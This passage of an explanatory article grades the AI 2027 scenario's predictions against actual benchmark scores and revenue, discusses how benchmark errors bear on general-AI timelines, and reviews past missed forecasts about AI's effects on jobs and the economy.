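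An event that *AI 2027* predicted for April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028 (after 37 months) at 65% of the predicted pace, or in December 2027 (after 32 months) at 75%. This assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which would delay events further unless AI sped up research enough to compensate.

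The overall figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on the test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's predictions. OpenAI's annual rate reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, while the prediction for the largest company was $38 billion.

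Grading these predictions takes judgment even when they are precise. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the results within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue. If they had counted every prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The graph in the original forecast contained an error and didn't match the model behind it, so time horizons were growing either slightly faster than predicted or at two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on which of the two is used. The finding that progress was slower than the scenario predicted is still fairly credible, because Lifland and Kokotajlo had little reason to exaggerate their own errors.

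Todd notes that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think a later date is more likely than not, so a delay of about a year would not count heavily against them.

### From benchmarks to general AI

Todd's comparison gives forecasters a reason to move their dates for general AI earlier, but by less than the benchmark errors suggest. Benchmarks favour work that is easy to mark, and developers can use the same kind of marking to train models, so benchmarks tend to cover the abilities improving fastest, with mathematics the extreme case.

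General AI also requires many abilities, so it arrives only when the last of them does. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 expected AI to master office work by 2045, learning on the job by 2050 and research mathematics by 2054. Their forecast for general AI would be 2054. If AI then mastered research mathematics in 2026, the forecast for general AI would move only to 2050, even though the mathematics forecast was wrong by 28 years.

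Researchers seem to have been wrong about the order of events as well as the pace. In the 2023 survey, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year later, researchers gave a date of 2054 for AI to solve a famous mathematics problem. AI Impacts calculated the two dates differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that researchers considered such a problem harder than almost any job. AI has now solved one while still doing badly at much ordinary office work. If the order was wrong, reaching a milestone that was expected late doesn't necessarily mean that those expected earlier are close.

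The errors still matter for forecasts of general AI because the same causes may affect abilities that nobody has measured well. If models improved faster than expected because companies spent more and found better training methods, those methods may also help models do office work.

The failed forecasts of the 1960s are weak evidence in the opposite direction. Simon and Minsky were extrapolating from programs that played games and proved simple theorems, and they had no measurements of how quickly machines were improving across many kinds of work. Current forecasters have such measurements, but progress on a narrow task may not carry over to others, and chess, which Simon made a forecast about, is an example. Deep Blue eventually played great chess but could do almost nothing else, although many early researchers had believed that such a machine would have captured the core of human intelligence.

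### Jobs and the economy

Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Most of the forecasters who did badly on these questions had expected rapid change.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, collects missed forecasts. In 2012, for example, the investor Vinod Khosla said that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's work on self-driving cars, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's licence at 16. By 2020 the company offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The United States now has more radiologists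 than it did then.

The website collects failures, so it can't show how often optimistic forecasts fail. It also judges Hinton partly by the number of radiologists, although his forecast was about how well machines would read scans. A machine could read most scans better than a radiologist, and the radiologist would still have plenty of other work, such as talking to other doctors and carrying out procedures. Hinton's advice about training was wrong because it assumed that machines' skill at reading scans would quickly reduce the need for radiologists, the kind of assumption Simon had avoided in 1960.

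Forecasters could underestimate how fast AI would advance and still be right about its effect on the economy. AI revenue of $100 billion a year is more than superforecasters expected, but only about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion that the United States produces annually. If that revenue doubled every year, it would reach the equivalent of about 10% of current US output in five years. The lack of a large economic effect so far is therefore poor evidence against one in the 2030s.
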